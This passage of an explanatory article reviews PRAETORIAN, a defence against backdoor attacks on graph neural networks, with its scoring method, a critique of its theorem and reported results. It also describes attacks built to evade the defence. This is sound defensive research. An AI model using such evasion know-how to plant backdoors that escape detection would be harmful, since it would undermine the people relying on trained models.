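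PRAETORIAN then spreads the combined scores along the graph's edges, so a high score on a trigger node also raises its victim's score. It ranks the labeled nodes by score and looks for the largest gap near the top, instead of flagging a fixed share. It flags nothing if the scores don't form two separate groups, or if no label occurs at least five times above the gap. Otherwise it treats the labels that pass this test as suspected target classes and searches for trigger nodes around the corresponding victims.

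This procedure matters as much as the scores, because the defence also has to decide which labels to train against. On PubMed, Yang and colleagues compared it with a simpler version that takes the 3% of nodes with the highest scores and treats their neighbours as victims. The simpler version found 94.5% of trigger nodes, more than the 86% found by the full method. But only 12% of the nodes it flagged were triggers, compared with 96% for the full method, and only 6% of its suspected victims were victims. Training against so many correct labels lowered clean accuracy from 84.2% to 79.0%, and the ASR was 66% instead of about 1%.

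Calculating the scores is slow because PRAETORIAN has to hide the candidate nodes one at a time. It took about 700 seconds on PubMed and 1,560 seconds on OGB-arxiv. Yang and colleagues describe a faster version that recalculates only the part of the graph around each hidden node.

### What the two-part theorem guarantees

Yang and colleagues also offer a theorem, which they present as a reason why an effective trigger must show up in at least one of two forms. Let $\Delta(S)$ be the change in the victim's class scores when part $S$ of trigger $T$ is added to the clean graph. They split the total change, $\Delta(T)$, into two parts:

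$$\Delta(T)=\text{EI}+\text{IC},\qquad \text{EI}=\sum_{i\in T}\Delta(\{i\})$$

EI is the sum of the effects that the trigger's components have separately. IC is the remaining effect, which comes from combining them. The theorem assumes that an effective trigger changes the class scores by at least some detectable amount $\Theta$. It follows that either EI or IC must have a length of at least $\Theta/2$.

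The proof takes one line. If both parts were shorter than $\Theta/2$, their sum would be shorter than $\Theta$, which contradicts the assumption.

For example, suppose each of two trigger nodes alone raises the target class's score by 1, and together they raise it by 5. EI is then 2 and IC is 3. If one node alone raises the score by 5 and the other has no effect at all, EI is 5 and IC is 0.

The theorem is correct, but it would hold for any way of splitting a quantity into two parts. Clean neighbours also influence a paper's prediction, separately and together, so a large EI or IC identifies a trigger only if clean neighbours have smaller values. The theorem sets no limit on the values for clean nodes, so it does not establish this.

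The scores PRAETORIAN computes also differ from EI and IC. Suppose either of two trigger nodes alone raises the target class's score by 4, and both together also raise it by 4. EI is 8 and IC is −4, but the external-influence score is zero because hiding one node while the other remains changes nothing. The internal-correlation score is even further from IC, because it measures how predictable a node's features are and doesn't involve the victim's prediction. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that both scores are proxies, because computing EI and IC exactly would require testing every subset of the trigger. The theorem motivates using two scores, but experiments are needed to show whether they work.

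### Each score catches different triggers

Yang and colleagues answered it by running the defence with one score at a time. These are the results on OGB-arxiv.

| Attack | ASR, internal correlation only | Trigger nodes found | ASR, external influence only | Trigger nodes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | 0.03% | 83% | 48.6% | 0% |
| GTA | 96.0% | 0% | 0.01% | 89% |
| UGBA | 0.16% | 91% | 99.1% | 0% |
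| DPGBA | 0.02% | 87% | 92.7% | 0% |

For GTA and DPGBA, the pattern matches the reasoning behind the two scores. GTA usually acts through one node with a strong effect, so hiding that node changes the victim's prediction, and an autoencoder has no other connected trigger nodes from which to predict the node's features. DPGBA connects its three trigger nodes to each other and, on OGB-arxiv, connects each of them to the victim. When one is hidden, the other two still control the prediction and also help the autoencoder predict the hidden node's features.

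External influence alone detected 77% of DPGBA's trigger nodes on Cora but none on OGB-arxiv. The number of edges may explain the difference, since the trigger on Cora attaches by a single edge.

UGBA doesn't fit this account. Yang and colleagues describe it as another single-node attack, so internal correlation should fail on it. On PubMed, internal correlation did find only 19% of the trigger nodes, but on OGB-arxiv it found 91%, while external influence found none. Internal correlation may have worked on OGB-arxiv because UGBA's trigger nodes closely resemble their victims there, so the victim's features are enough to predict the direction of the trigger node's features. That would not explain why hiding the trigger node had so little effect.

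Some of the averages seem to include runs in which detection failed completely. With external influence alone, the defence found exactly 80% of DPGBA's victims on Cora, also with exactly 80% precision, and the ASR was 19.1%. Four perfect runs and one complete failure with an ASR of about 96% would give these figures. Such failures are likely because the defence separates victims by a gap in the scores, which tends to identify either the whole group or nothing. Using both scores appears to prevent this, since the full method's average ASR against DPGBA was at most 2.2% on any dataset.

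### Predictable features without similar neighbours

CoGBD and PRAETORIAN both detect DPGBA's trigger nodes, but for reasons that seem to conflict. CoGBD finds them because they don't resemble their neighbours, while PRAETORIAN, using internal correlation, finds them because their neighbours predict them unusually well.

The two findings are compatible if the mismatch follows a repeated pattern. Suppose every trigger has three linked nodes with features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each node has a cosine similarity of 0 with the average of the other two, so CoGBD would give it a high score. But after training on 40 such triggers, an autoencoder can learn that a node linked to (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) has the features (0, 0, 1), and then predict the hidden node perfectly. By contrast, a clean physics paper generally resembles its neighbours, but they aren't enough to predict exactly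 which words it contains.

DPGBA produces a different trigger for each victim, so its patterns don't repeat exactly. But the same generator produces them all, using one learned rule to turn each victim's features into trigger features, and an autoencoder could learn to approximate that rule. The triggers would then be easy to recognize as a group even if each node's features were typical, which is how a defence can exceed the limit on tests of a single node.

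This explanation is an inference, because neither paper measures both properties on the same triggers, but one result is consistent with it. Yang and colleagues tested DPGBA with only one trigger node per victim and with victims that already belonged to the target class. PRAETORIAN found 26% of the trigger nodes with ten victims, 60% with 40 and 90% with 160. More examples of a pattern should make it easier to learn, although a larger attack may also strengthen the external-influence signal.

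A simpler alternative, suggested by the disagreement over pruning, is that Yang and colleagues may have used a version of DPGBA whose triggers resemble their victims. A trigger node's features could then be predicted from its neighbours simply because their features are similar, and the two defences would have detected different properties of different triggers.

### Results for the full method

With both scores and the final training step, PRAETORIAN reduced DPGBA's ASR to 0.2% on Cora, 2.2% on PubMed and 0.0% on Flickr and OGB-arxiv. It detected all of DPGBA's trigger nodes on Cora, PubMed and Flickr, and 87% on OGB-arxiv. Its lowest detection rate was 70%, for SBA's trigger nodes on PubMed, but the ASR still fell to 0.9%. Clean accuracy averaged 68.8% across all 16 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 69.5% for models trained on clean graphs.

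Yang and colleagues then tested attacks designed to evade their own defence. PRAETORIAN was least effective against the version of DPGBA with one trigger node and true labels. With ten victims, it found only about a quarter of the trigger nodes and lowered the ASR from 53.7% to 18.1%, the highest ASR remaining for any attack of this type. Some of that 18.1% may not come from the backdoor, since uniform guessing on Cora would give 14.3%.

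Another attack kept an ASR above 80%, but only by inserting so much material that clean accuracy on Cora fell by at least ten percentage points. Yang and colleagues use this result to argue that attackers must choose between a weak attack and an obvious one. Their results on PubMed support a milder version of the claim, because a similar ASR there reduced accuracy by as little as two points, which a defender could easily overlook. They argue that the attack would still be conspicuous because it adds so many links that simply counting each node's neighbours would reveal it.

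Full knowledge of the defence didn't help the attacker keep the backdoor. An attack trained directly against PRAETORIAN had an ASR of 98.1% without the defence and 0.0% with it. The attack still reduced clean accuracy on Cora to 71.6%, and the defence lowered this further to 68.1%. Attacks with several target classes, and attacks that used weaker triggers in training than at test time, had an ASR of at most 2.2% after the defence.

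All of these figures come from Yang and colleagues, who invented PRAETORIAN and report averages over five runs without error bars. They did not compare it with CoGBD, and Pan and Chen did not include it in their tests. Yang and colleagues also did not test it against SPEAR, which defeats RIGBD. External influence may be a poor test for SPEAR, because it measures how a node changes the predictions for its neighbours, while SPEAR's trigger mainly has to change the prediction for the node that carries it.
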